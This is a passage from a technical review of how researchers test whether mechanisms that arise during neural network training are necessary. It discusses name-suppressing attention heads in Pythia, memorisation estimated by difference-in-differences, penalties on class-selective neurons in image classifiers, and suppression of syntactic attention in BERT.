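They attribute it to two computations that develop at different times. Early in training, some heads copy the repeated name towards the output, and a head that lowers that name's score becomes active only later. The timing fits in the 160M model, where the head that does most of the lowering at the end of training gives the repeated mention 0.9% of its attention at the low point, 85% a thousand steps later and 93% at the end.

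Dahiya and Blondin tested this account with three kinds of intervention. They measured the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated name.

*Output replacement* tests whether the copying heads do harm at the low point. Dahiya and Blondin chose the heads on one set of prompts, then replaced each head's output on other prompts with its average over sentences that repeat no name. The measure rose by 0.80, 0.29 and 0.38 in the three models. In the 160M model they also compared the chosen heads with 200 other sets of heads that had similar attention and output strength. On the prompts for that comparison, replacing the chosen heads' outputs improved the measure by 1.09, compared with 0.06 for the best of the other sets. In a separately trained 160M model the two figures were 0.319 and 0.316, so the evidence there is weaker.

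*Activation grafting* runs the final checkpoint on a prompt and copies the suppressing head's output into the early network as it processes the same prompt. This raised the measure by 0.58 in the 160M model and 0.75 in the 410M model. Grafting a control head with output of similar size changed it by 0.01 and −0.35, respectively. But the final network used its other mature parts to compute the grafted output, so that output may carry information the early network could not have produced.

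*Parameter transplantation* avoids this problem. Dahiya and Blondin copied the mature head's weights into the early network, which then computed the head's output from its own activations.

| Model | Early network | With the mature head | End of training | Gap closed | Gap closed by eight random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | −0.75 | 0.85 | 3.79 | 35% | −5% |
| 410M | −0.70 | 1.88 | 3.09 | 68% | 11% |
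| 1B | −0.54 | 0.98 | 3.23 | 41% | 6% |

(The random heads are an easier control than they sound, because the draw excluded the twenty heads that most strongly favour the correct name.)

Multiplying the early head's own output by 16 left the 160M and 410M models below chance, so the early head was not just a weak version of the mature one.

The timing shows only that the head became active as the behaviour recovered. The head might have been a by-product of the recovery, or useless until the rest of the network had matured. The transplant is evidence against both possibilities, because the early network could already use the head, and the head's learned weights were a large part of what that network lacked.

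The transplant still says nothing about how learning would have gone without the head. In the notation used earlier, Y(m, w) is the score with the mechanism present or absent (m) and the rest of the network in state w. Let Wₑ be the rest of the network at the early checkpoint and W₁ the rest at the end of ordinary training. The two experiments on the suppressing head measure:

- transplanting it into the early network: Y(1, Wₑ) − Y(0, Wₑ)
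- replacing its output at the end: Y(1, W₁) − Y(0, W₁)

Both Wₑ and W₁ come from ordinary training. Calculating the effect of suppressing the head throughout training also requires W₀, the rest of the network as it develops without the head. No published checkpoint contains W₀.

Two results hint that W₀ would include a substitute. Replacing the head's output at the end of training lowered the measure by 1.6 to 2.7, yet the three models still chose the right name 78%, 90% and 99% of the time. In two GPT-2 models trained from different seeds, different heads did the suppressing. If either of two heads can take on this role depending on the seed, blocking one might move the role to the other.

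The early copying does harm at the low point, but a network that never copied the repeated name might never learn to suppress it. Dahiya and Blondin also consider that copying might come first because of the training data. They conclude that telling these explanations apart would require changing the data, or intervening in training to change how copying develops and measuring the effect on suppression.

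### Why g-methods are hard to use on training records

The g-formula and inverse probability weighting were made for records with treatment-confounder feedback, but they are a poor fit for training records. An analyst using them to recover the missing comparison would take the mechanism's strength at each checkpoint as the treatment, other measurements of the network as time-varying confounders, and final behaviour as the outcome. These records do have treatment-confounder feedback, because a mechanism that forms early changes what the rest of the network learns, and the rest then affects both the mechanism and the behaviour.

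The zidovudine study followed 2,178 men, whereas the original Pythia release has one run at each size. Van der Wal and colleagues bring the total to ten for models of up to 410 million weights. Each run has 154 checkpoints, but these are like repeated measurements of one patient. The runs are also very similar. If all ten form a mechanism within the same few thousand steps, no run shows what happens without it. The only two runs that stood out on final accuracy also had sudden spikes in their loss, so they probably differed from the others in many ways.

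Positivity requires every treatment to have some chance of occurring in every state, and more runs would not make this true. Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, trained 32 small GPT-2 models with software that made each run fully repeatable. Runs with the same seed were identical to the last bit after 199 steps, even on two different machines. In such a system, the full state and the coming data determine the next state, so every other state has probability 0. No run with the same history received a different treatment, so the g-formula has no runs to average over and weighting has none to count more than once.

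The analyst can make the next step random again by leaving something out of the state, such as the coming batches, which were chosen by a shuffle. But a single batch barely changes any one mechanism, and it changes everything else in the network at the same time. Small differences build up, especially early in training, as Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) confirm in *The Butterfly Effect*. When Speck and Shepard changed one of the 256 sequences in a single early batch, the final weights moved by up to 44% of the usual distance between runs from different seeds. The resulting networks differ a lot, but not in one mechanism with the rest held equal.

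Adjusting only for the loss and a few other scores makes positivity easier to satisfy but exchangeability doubtful. Data order is one common cause of the mechanism and the behaviour that such scores can miss. A stretch of text with many repeated phrases could strengthen copying heads and also teach the network other ways to produce the same behaviour, and the network trains on about a million sequences between one Pythia checkpoint and the next. The learning rate is another common cause, since it changes over training and affects everything the network learns. But every run of a given size follows the same schedule, so there are no runs of that size with different rates at the same step to compare.

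Determinism does help an analyst who uses the update rule. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) estimates, without retraining, what would have happened if certain training steps had been skipped. The method starts with the exact change that a step made to the weights and approximates how each later step would have altered that change. In the simplest case, with one weight and no momentum, each later step multiplies the change by 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate and h is the curvature of the loss. If ηh is 0.1, about 12% of the change is left after 20 steps. The approximation assumes that the runs with and without the skipped steps stay close together, which is least likely early in training, when small disturbances grow. The method also can't isolate the effect of a single mechanism, because it estimates the effect of skipping updates, and no set of updates builds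 only one mechanism.

### A natural experiment in the order of the data

Training records are much better suited to questions about individual texts. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, by Lesci, Meister and colleagues, uses difference-in-differences with texts as the units. A single run therefore supplies thousands of units, and shuffling determines when the model trains on each one.

They compare texts that the model trained on at step g with held-out texts that it never trained on. Let Y be the log-probability that the model gives a text, and let c be a later checkpoint. The difference-in-differences estimate is:

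(average Y at c − average Y just before g, for the trained texts) − (the same change for the held-out texts)

For example, if the average for the trained texts rises from −300 to −280 while the average for the held-out texts rises from −310 to −295, the estimated effect is 20 − 15 = 5. The subtraction removes the model's general improvement, including the learning rate's influence on it, because both averages come from the same checkpoints.

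The identifying assumption, *parallel trends*, is that without training on the trained texts, the model's predictions of them would have improved by the same average amount as its predictions of the held-out texts. The two groups need not be equally easy to predict at the start. Nobody can check the assumption directly, but random shuffling makes it plausible. Most applications of the method in economics lack that support. The estimate also assumes that training on a text has no effect before it happens.

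Lesci and colleagues applied the method to Pythia models from 70 million to 12 billion weights, using 14,300 training texts and 2,000 held-out ones at 96 checkpoints. Larger models memorised more and for longer, while the smallest showed no lasting memorisation. Texts from early in training had a larger immediate effect, but memorisation of many of them had disappeared by the end of the first pass through the data, when it was strongest for the most recent texts. Lesci and colleagues suggest that the learning rate explains this, because large updates early in training store a text strongly but the large updates that follow overwrite it. This explanation is a hypothesis, because early and late texts differ in position as well as learning rate.

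In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) chose at random which passages to insert into the training data and how many times, from zero to 256. They also trained six models with 1 billion weights, inserting the passages only during part of training. Passages inserted only in the first quarter were not memorised by the end, and insertion in the last quarter led to more memorisation than spreading the passages throughout. There was only one run for each period, but the results agree with the estimate from the natural experiment. They differ from those of an earlier study of Pythia, which had found that a text's position in training made no difference to memorisation.

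*Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025), a follow-up by Lesci and other researchers, uses a different design choice, the cut-off for a language model's vocabulary. The vocabulary is a fixed list of words and word fragments, and the cut-off for inclusion is somewhat arbitrary. The paper estimates the effect of inclusion by comparing fragments that just made the list with ones that just missed it, a method called regression discontinuity. The effect grew as training went on.

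Speck and Shepard measured the effect of a single exposure directly. At step 200 of 9,536, they replaced one sequence in a batch with text containing a short passage, and repeated this with eight seeds and different passages. They compared models that had seen one of two prose passages with models that had seen the other. Fifty steps later, models had a lower loss on the passage they had seen. The difference was 0.039 for one passage and 0.044 for the other, with the same sign for all eight seeds. At the end of training they detected no difference for either passage. For the first passage they could have detected a difference of 0.025, so the effect had probably shrunk. For the second they could have detected only a difference of at least 0.079, which is larger than the effect at fifty steps, so the final result cannot show whether the model forgot that passage.

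## Class-selective neurons in image classifiers

Some neurons in an image classifier respond much more strongly to one class of picture, such as cats, than to the others. This selectivity alone does not show that the network uses these neurons to recognise cats. Researchers have tested whether it does by ablating the neurons, penalising selectivity throughout training, and penalising it only during certain periods of training.

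Most of the classifiers in these experiments are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. The studies count each filter as one neuron and average its activation over all positions in the image.

### The selectivity index

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, borrowed a measure from neuroscience:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

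Here μ_max is the neuron's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest its average over all other classes. Activations in these networks are never negative, so the index runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose a neuron in an image classifier has an average activation of 3 for cats and 1 for everything else. Its selectivity is (3 − 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5. A neuron that responded only to cats would score 1, and one that responded equally to every class would score 0.

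A neuron with a low score can still be informative. Suppose another neuron has an activation of 2 for each of five kinds of animal and 0 for each of five kinds of vehicle. It separates animals from vehicles perfectly, but μ_rest is (4 × 2) / 9 = 0.89, so its selectivity is only 1.11 / 2.89 = 0.38.

### Ablating selective neurons

Morcos and colleagues ablated neurons one at a time and measured how much the loss on test images rose. In a small network that classified handwritten digits, a neuron's selectivity barely predicted the rise in loss (a rank correlation of 0.095). In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so ablating more selective neurons tended to raise the loss less. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective neurons might even be harmful.

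In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) objected that overall accuracy hides damage to individual classes. In a network trained to recognise 365 kinds of place, they ablated a neuron that responded to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. A 23-point fall in one class out of 365 lowers the overall average by only 0.06 points. Across the network, ablating more selective neurons reduced overall accuracy less, but caused a larger drop in the class that suffered most.

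Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, found that the relationship between a neuron's selectivity and its importance also depends on whether the analyst pools the layers. Suppose that two first-layer neurons have selectivities of 0.1 and 0.2, and ablating them individually lowers accuracy by 4 and 5 points. Two second-layer neurons have selectivities of 0.6 and 0.7, and ablating them individually lowers accuracy by 1 and 2 points. The more selective neuron matters more within each layer, but when the layers are pooled, the more selective neurons tend to matter less. Amjad and colleagues found this reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, in small networks without convolutions. Deeper layers were more selective and also more redundant. In one layer, about 100 neurons were enough for full accuracy, but it took ablating about 250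 to destroy it.

Simpson's paradox cannot fully explain the earlier result, because Morcos and colleagues also calculated the correlation within each layer, and most of the negative relationship came from the early layers. Their convolutional networks used batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training. Amjad and colleagues found only a weak relationship in networks that used it.

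Ablation doesn't settle whether a network has to learn selective neurons, because it tests only networks that have already learned them. It can also miss a property that several neurons share. For these reasons, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, intervened in training instead.

### Penalising selectivity throughout training

Leavitt and Morcos trained networks to minimise

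L − αS

where L is the usual loss and S is the mean selectivity of the network's neurons. A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. They averaged S within each layer and then across layers, so that large layers would not dominate. They left out the output layer, whose neurons have to be selective because each one stands for a class. For each value of α they trained 20 networks from different seeds.

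| Network and data | Normal selectivity | Reduced selectivity | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.22 | +2.0 points |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.12 | None detected |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | About 0.09 (2.5 times lower) | None |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | About 0.01 (20 times lower) | About −2 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | 0.03 | About −1 point |

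(ResNets and VGG16 are standard convolutional designs, and the number in each name is the number of layers. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes.)

The gain in the first row came at α = −1, where ResNet18's accuracy rose from 51.57% to 53.60%. Stronger penalties gave smaller gains, and those beyond about α = −3.5 reduced accuracy. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy in all three networks even at the smallest value tested, and ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25% at α = 5.

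With 20 seeds per setting, the total effect of the penalty is clear, but it is less clear that ResNet18 improved because it lost selectivity. Regularisers often improve test accuracy by discouraging a network from memorising its training examples, and the penalty may have done this independently of its effect on selectivity. The networks rewarded for selectivity are a partial control. They trained with the same extra term with its sign reversed and got worse, so adding such a term is not enough to produce the gain. The gain could still come from side effects that only the penalty has.

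When Leavitt and Morcos penalised selectivity in only the first three layers of ResNet18, much of the accuracy gain remained. Penalising only the last three layers raised accuracy by less than half a point at best, and lowered it in ResNet20. Selectivity therefore seems less useful in early layers than in late ones.

Whether selectivity helps also depends on the test. In a follow-up, *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos found that networks with less selectivity coped better with naturalistic distortions of the images, while those with more selectivity coped better with adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to fool a classifier.

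### Checking that selectivity had not moved

A network could score lower on the index but remain just as selective if its selectivity were spread over several neurons. Suppose neuron p has an activation of 2 for cats and 1 for dogs, and neuron q has 1 for cats and 2 for dogs. With only these two classes, each neuron has a selectivity of 1/3. But the next layer can easily compute the combination 2p − q, which is perfectly selective because it is 3 for cats and 0 for dogs.

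A network could also add a constant to a neuron's activations. Adding 4 to the cat neuron's averages of 3 and 1 raises them to 7 and 5 and lowers the neuron's selectivity from 0.5 to 0.17. The difference between the averages is still 2, and the next layer can subtract the constant.

Leavitt and Morcos first checked for hidden selectivity with canonical correlation analysis, which measures how different two sets of activations are after allowing for any reversible linear recombination of the neurons. If the penalty only led networks to mix or shift their activations, a penalised network should be as similar to an ordinary one as to another penalised network from a different seed. In ResNet18, penalised networks differed more from ordinary networks than from each other at every penalty strength except the weakest, α = −0.1. In ResNet20, this held at every strength.

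This shows that the penalty did more than rearrange the activations, but it does not show that the additional change was in selectivity. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched each layer for the combinations of neurons with the highest selectivity. They chose the combinations using one set of images and measured their selectivity on another, after subtracting each combination's minimum so that an added constant could not hide selectivity. The stronger the penalty during training, the less selectivity they found.

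The last two convolutional layers were an exception, because there the search recovered about as much selectivity from penalised networks as from ordinary ones. The penalised networks apparently did not need highly selective single neurons near the output, but they still held class information there in a form that was easy to extract. Leavitt and Morcos's conclusion that selectivity is unnecessary is therefore best read as a claim about individual neurons.

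### Penalising selectivity at different times

In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) examined the order of events in training to find out why networks learn selective neurons if they can do without them. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and over a million pictures. The network's main body consists of four successive modules. Selectivity rose sharply in all four during the first epoch (one pass through the data). It then fell over the next few epochs in the first three modules but stayed high in the last.

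Ranadive and colleagues then ablated neurons at different epochs, starting with the most selective. In two of the first three modules, this did more damage early in training than later, relative to the network's accuracy at the time. The trend was less clear in the third. But at every epoch in all three modules, ablating neurons in random order did more damage than ablating the most selective ones first.

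In the main experiment, they applied Leavitt and Morcos's penalty to the first three modules, with α = −20 and five seeds per condition. They plotted the accuracies as curves and did not give exact values.

| When the penalty was on | Accuracy compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| From the start | Clearly worse, and still worse after 60 epochs |
| From epoch 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 onwards | About the same |
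| First four epochs only | Worse at first, recovered by epoch 20 |

Starting the penalty after a single epoch did almost no harm, so Ranadive and colleagues conclude that selectivity matters most during the first epoch. They speculate that the network behaves almost like a single linear layer during that epoch, so later modules can use crude class-selective features from earlier ones as a shortcut. Consistent with this, they found that representations in early and late modules were much more alike during that epoch than later in training.

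### Do the two studies conflict?

Leavitt and Morcos concluded that networks do not need selective neurons, and Ranadive and colleagues that networks need them early in training. Timing cannot explain the difference, because Leavitt and Morcos also applied their penalty from the start. The studies differ in several other ways:

| | Leavitt and Morcos | Ranadive and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main networks | ResNet18, ResNet20, VGG16 | ResNet-50 |
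| Classes in the data | 200 or 10 | 1,000 |
| Where the penalty applied | All layers except the output | First three of four modules |
| Strength | Many values, with the best result at α = −1 | Mostly α = −20 |
| Length of training | 90 or 200 epochs | Mostly 20 epochs |

The strength of the penalty accounts for much of the disagreement. At α = −1, Ranadive and colleagues also found little difference between penalised and ordinary networks, and the harm appeared at α = −5 and below. Leavitt and Morcos's ResNet18 got worse once α fell below about −3.5. The α values are not exactly comparable, because the two studies averaged selectivity over different layers. But both found that a mild penalty from the start of training is harmless or helpful, and that a strong one usually does harm.

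Differences in architecture probably matter less, because Ranadive and colleagues repeated the experiment with ResNet18 and ResNet34, and the strong penalty again did more harm when applied from the start than from epoch 5. The data may matter more, since ResNet20 lost nearly all its selectivity on CIFAR-10 while its accuracy fell by only about 2 points. Telling ten classes apart may require less of whatever the penalty disturbs.

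The short training is a smaller concern. Leavitt and Morcos found that, for some values of α between −2 and 1, ResNet18 took up to 51 epochs instead of 35 to reach 95% of its best accuracy. A network that looks worse at epoch 20 may therefore only be learning more slowly. To address this, Ranadive and colleagues trained for 60 epochs with the penalty on, and the gap did not close.

Their study adds that the effect of a strong penalty depends on when it begins. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) had used Leavitt and Morcos's results to argue that selectivity in single neurons "may be a red herring" for understanding networks. It may be a red herring for understanding finished networks but not for understanding how they learn.

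### A temporary need or a disturbance?

Class selectivity in the early modules seems to be needed only temporarily, because suppressing it from the start is harmful but suppressing it late is not. In the invented example given earlier, early suppression caused a permanent loss. Here, the network recovered when Ranadive and colleagues lifted the penalty after four epochs, so suppressing selectivity in the first epoch does not cause permanent harm.

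The network might still need a burst of selectivity at some point, and lifting the penalty might have allowed a late one. Tracking selectivity after the penalty ends would test this. If accuracy recovered without a burst, the network did not need one.

The other possibility is that a strong penalty disturbs an untrained network regardless of what selectivity does. A network that guesses evenly among 1,000 classes has a loss of ln 1,000 = 6.9. If mean selectivity were 0.3, a penalty with α = −20 would add 6, nearly as much as the classification loss itself. But the same penalty did little harm when it started at epoch 1, so its strength alone can't be the explanation, and the untrained network would also have to be more fragile.

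According to *One Period to Rule Them All* (2025), the early epochs determine whether many training methods, including regularisation, succeed. Ranadive and colleagues themselves cite a 2019 study by Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, which found that some ordinary regularisers had little effect if imposed only after the early phase of training. So a penalty can matter only early in training even if it has nothing to do with class selectivity.

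A general disturbance to training could also explain some of Ranadive and colleagues' other results. Rewarding selectivity in the first few epochs also did harm, and both the penalty and the reward led networks to predict a few classes too often at first. Ranadive and colleagues infer that the network normally learns about the right amount of selectivity, but pushing an untrained network hard in any direction might have the same effects. In ResNet18 and ResNet34, selectivity surged only in the last two modules, yet penalizing it early in training still did harm. This weakens the case that a surge throughout the early layers is essential, although the surge in the third module might be enough.

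The size of the training batches raises a further doubt. Leavitt and Morcos calculated selectivity separately for each batch, with roughly 20 to 26 pictures per class. Ranadive and colleagues describe batches of 256 pictures, which would contain about 226 of the 1,000 classes, about 198 of them with only one picture each. If they also calculated the penalty batch by batch, they mostly penalized neurons for responding more strongly to one picture than to others. That would discourage selectivity for edges and textures as well as for classes, and a network may well need selectivity for edges and textures early on.

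A placebo penalty could help separate these explanations. The experimenter would sort the pictures into random groups, calculate the same index for those groups, and penalise it just as strongly during the first epoch. If accuracy fell as much as with the real classes, class selectivity would not be the reason. The batches would need many pictures per class, because with one picture per group the placebo and the real penalty would be identical. Another test would penalise only selectivity above the level found in finished networks, which would remove the surge without driving selectivity towards zero.

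### Later evidence

No one seems to have published a direct replication of the timed experiment. The closest later test of suppression is *Learning from Emergence* (2023), which studies neurons that respond to a single feature. Inhibiting these neurons gave equal or better performance in a language model, an image model and a recurrent network. Simpler ways of deactivating them risked making the networks rely on them more.

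*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) repeats ablation at each checkpoint of a language model, much as Ranadive and colleagues did for their classifier. Neurons that recur across separately trained models mattered more than other neurons at every checkpoint, whereas selective neurons in ResNet-50's first three modules never mattered more than random ones. *IRIS* (2026) describes how a vision transformer develops a different kind of selectivity, for the orientation of edges. Its early layers became selective very early in training, while its deep layers gradually lost some of their selectivity. Without an intervention, we cannot tell from these observations whether the deep layers had needed that selectivity.

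Ablating a trained classifier's selective neurons and then retraining it would show whether it can replace them. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) describes a similar experiment, but ranks neurons by the size of their weights. After 20 epochs of retraining on CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 recovered from the loss of any group except the top 10%. Without that group, their accuracy stayed at about 10%, which is chance. A new network performs well above chance after 20 epochs, so the ablation may have blocked signals from passing through the network rather than removed knowledge that it could not relearn.

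## Syntactic attention in BERT

Chen and colleagues, whose argument about vestigial components was discussed earlier, tried a training penalty on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT is a *masked* language model, which means that the training program hides 15% of the words in a text and the network fills them in from the words on both sides.

Some of BERT's attention heads link words that are grammatically related. Earlier research had found that removing these heads from a trained network does more damage than removing others. Chen and colleagues wanted to know whether a network has to develop such heads to learn grammar.

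### Scoring structure and ability

In "Small birds build nests", *small* describes *birds*, while *birds* and *nests* are the subject and object of *build*. Grammarians draw these relations as a tree in which each word has one parent, except the main verb, which has none. *Birds* is the parent of *small*, and *build* is the parent of *birds* and *nests*.

One attention head may link adjectives to their nouns, and another may link verbs to their objects. Chen and colleagues call this specialisation *syntactic attention structure*. They measure it in three steps:

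1. For each word, find the other word with the strongest attention link to it, in either direction. This is the head's guess at the parent.
2. For each grammatical relation, such as adjective to noun, pick the head whose guesses are most often right.
3. Using the chosen heads, count the share of all words whose parent they find.

The result is the *unlabeled attachment score*. Chen and colleagues calculated it on 1,000 documents from the *Wall Street Journal*, using an automatic parser's output as the correct answers. The score measures where attention goes, but not whether the network uses the information there.

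They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a test with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The experimenter hides each word of a sentence in turn and adds up the log-probabilities the network gives to the hidden words. The network is right if the acceptable sentence gets the higher total, so guessing scores 0.5.

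### Structure first, ability after

In ordinary training from three seeds, the structure score jumped abruptly and then levelled off. The loss fell steeply during the jump and went on falling after it, and only then did the BLiMP score start to climb. Chen and colleagues dated each change by the sharpest upward bend in its curve, which is the time t that maximises

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

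where f is the score and Δ is a fixed number of steps. Using the same rule for both curves avoids the trouble with unequal thresholds described earlier. The order is still only weak evidence that the structure produces the ability.

In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Naomi Saphra, one of the paper's authors, suggests another kind of evidence. If structure and behaviour are correlated across many random starting points, with everything else controlled for, they are probably linked. BERT does not pass this test. Across 25 publicly released BERT runs, Chen and colleagues found no correlation between the structure score and either BLiMP or the loss. (They report R² values of −317 and −2821. An ordinary regression with an intercept cannot give a negative R² on the data it was fitted to, so these numbers don't measure the strength of a correlation in the usual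 way.)

This doesn't rule out a causal link, because all 25 runs came from the same training procedure and may not have differed enough in structure to reveal one.

### The penalty

To create larger differences, Chen and colleagues added a term to the usual loss:

L = L_MLM + λ Σ γ(x, y)

The sum covers every parent x and dependent y in the text. For each pair, γ(x, y) is the strongest attention from x to y in any head of any layer, plus the strongest attention from y to x. λ was 0.001 for suppression and negative for promotion.

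Here is the sum for the example sentence, with invented attention weights:

| Parent and dependent | Strongest attention, parent to dependent | Strongest attention, dependent to parent | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| birds, small | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| build, birds | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| build, nests | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The total is 3.3, so the penalty adds only 0.0033 to the loss. But the training texts were 512 word pieces long. If one has 400 words with parents and an average γ of 1.1, the formula as written adds 0.44, which is substantial compared with a normal loss of 1.77 after 100,000 steps.

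For each pair of grammatically related words, and in each direction, the penalty depends only on the head with the strongest attention between them. If training weakens the attention in that head, the penalty shifts to the next strongest. The penalty therefore stays low only if attention between grammatically related words is low in every head.

### Results of suppression and promotion

Chen and colleagues trained three networks in each condition. GLUE is an average score on language-understanding tasks, after some further training on each task.

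| Condition | Loss, 100,000 steps | BLiMP | GLUE | Loss, 300,000 steps | BLiMP | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.55 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Suppression throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 1.76 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Promotion throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 2.17 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Suppression for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 1.55 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

(The paper describes 100,000 steps as about 13 million tokens, or word pieces. With 256 texts per batch and 512 tokens per text, the right figure is about 13 billion.)

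Suppression clearly raised the loss, since the increase of 0.25 is many times its standard error. The fall in BLiMP is less certain. Chen and colleagues mark the difference at 100,000 steps as significant on a one-sided test, but the rounded figures give a p-value of about 0.07. By 300,000 steps the difference in BLiMP had grown from 0.07 to 0.13, but the standard errors had also grown, and the difference was still less than two standard errors.

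Promoting the structure made it appear earlier and improved the loss early in training, but made the loss much worse later. It made no detectable difference to BLiMP scores at 100,000 steps. So having more of the structure than usual didn't make the model much better at grammar, even if having less made it worse.

### A rival strategy

In networks with the structure suppressed, the loss fell sharply at around step 6,000, well before the usual drop. For a while, these networks did better than ordinary ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that the networks had learned another strategy, which competes with the structure.

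Chen and colleagues hid one word in text fragments of different lengths to find out how the suppressed networks guessed it. These networks improved first on long fragments and only later on short ones. Their attention also depended less on how close two words were. Chen and colleagues think the networks were using the general content of a passage rather than the words beside the missing one. The evidence from attention is a little shaky, because they describe each word's attention as more spread out than normal in the text but less spread out in a figure caption.

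### When the penalty ends

Chen and colleagues also trained networks on static schedules, with the suppression penalty on from the start until step k and ordinary training afterwards. They varied k across networks.

Removing the penalty at step 3,000 made the structure appear sooner than usual, with a larger jump. Removing it later delayed the jump and made it smaller, and eventually there was no clear jump. But networks did worst on loss, GLUE and BLiMP when the penalty was removed around step 6,000, while the rival strategy was taking hold.

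The benefit of stopping at step 3,000 is small and disappears by 300,000 steps. Chen and colleagues chose that release time because it gave the best loss at 100,000 steps, so part of its 0.02 advantage over ordinary training may be luck.

Whether this schedule suppressed the structure is also debatable. In ordinary training the structure appears well after step 10,000, so a penalty that stops at step 3,000 ends before there is much to suppress. The penalty must have changed something earlier. Chen and colleagues suggest that the networks learned certain associations between words more quickly, and that these later helped them build the structure.

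When networks are compared at the same training step, those released from suppression later have had less time to recover, and might do worse for that reason alone. At step 100,000, a network released at step 3,000 has had 97,000 steps of ordinary training, while one released at step 50,000 has had only 50,000. Chen and colleagues therefore also measured every network exactly 50,000 steps after release. This equalises recovery time but not total training, since the first network is then at step 53,000 and the second at step 100,000. No single comparison can equalise both, because total training is suppression plus recovery. The overall pattern was the same in both comparisons, so neither difference in training time is likely to explain it.

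The learning rate is harder to rule out as an explanation. It rose over the first 10,000 steps, so networks released at steps 3,000 and 6,000 resumed ordinary training at different rates. Chen and colleagues conclude that changing the training settings during an abrupt transition is especially harmful. Repeating the experiment with a shorter or longer warm-up would show whether the worst release time depends on the rival strategy or the learning rate.

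### Critical learning periods

A *critical learning period* is a time early in development when a temporary deficit causes permanent harm. For example, if a kitten has one eye covered during this period, its sight in that eye may never become normal.

Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, found something similar in image classifiers. They blurred the training pictures by shrinking them from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarging them again. After a set number of epochs, they switched to sharp pictures and trained for another 160 epochs, so every network got as much training on sharp pictures as the control, which never saw blurred ones. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final accuracy was much lower, with up to three times as many errors.

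In that design, as in the one used on BERT, a deficit that ends later has also lasted longer, so the effects of timing and duration can't be separated. Achille and colleagues separated them by blurring the pictures for exactly 40 epochs and varying when the blurring started. The harm was greatest at around epoch 30, while the network was still learning quickly, and late windows did little or no harm. Chen and colleagues didn't run the equivalent experiment, so it is unclear whether long suppression blocks the structure because of its length or because the network misses a particular period. Applying the penalty for 3,000 steps at a time, from different starting points, would help to settle this.

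What the network learns during the deficit also seems to matter. Turning the pictures upside down did no lasting harm. Replacing them with random noise did some, but less than blurring them, even though noise contains no information about the pictures. Achille and colleagues' explanation is that the network learns from blurred pictures that there is no fine detail to find. Similarly, long suppression could harm BERT because the network meanwhile learns the rival strategy for filling in words.

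Learning something else first can also be harmless. In *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024) trained models on one language and then on another. The models learned the second language at least as well as models trained on both from the start. Unlike human adults, they forgot the first language once training on it stopped. They showed the human pattern, learning the second language less well and retaining the first, only when the researchers added a regulariser that made the weights harder to change after the first language. Training a language model therefore doesn't inevitably produce critical periods. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) reports them in simpler networks, whose layers only multiply and add, and finds that they depend mainly on the number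 of layers and the structure of the data.

Chen and colleagues are inconsistent about whether BERT has a critical period. In the introduction, they suggest that one ends at the onset of the rival strategy. They later deny this because networks learn the suppressed behaviour as soon as the penalty ends. This is true of the networks released from the penalty at step 3,000, but not of those released much later, which never showed a sudden jump in that behaviour. In an appendix, they add that the critical period does not hold "at scale", but their evidence is that brief suppression stops helping by 300,000 steps, which has no bearing on whether long suppression does permanent harm.

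### Is the structure necessary?

Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for grammatical ability. Their results don't support this if "necessary" means that the ability disappears without the structure. Guessing scores 0.5 on BLiMP, so the drop from 0.74 to 0.67 removes 7 of the 24 percentage points above chance. At 300,000 steps, the drop is 13 of 25 points. Chen and colleagues also concede that the network eventually develops other ways to represent some of these abilities.

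The networks released from suppression late in training are also a problem for the claim. They never showed the usual jump in structure, yet Chen and colleagues report only limited damage to their loss, GLUE and BLiMP scores. The structure may have returned too gradually to count as a jump. But much of the harm from suppression throughout training may also come from the penalty itself, which was still restricting attention when training ended.

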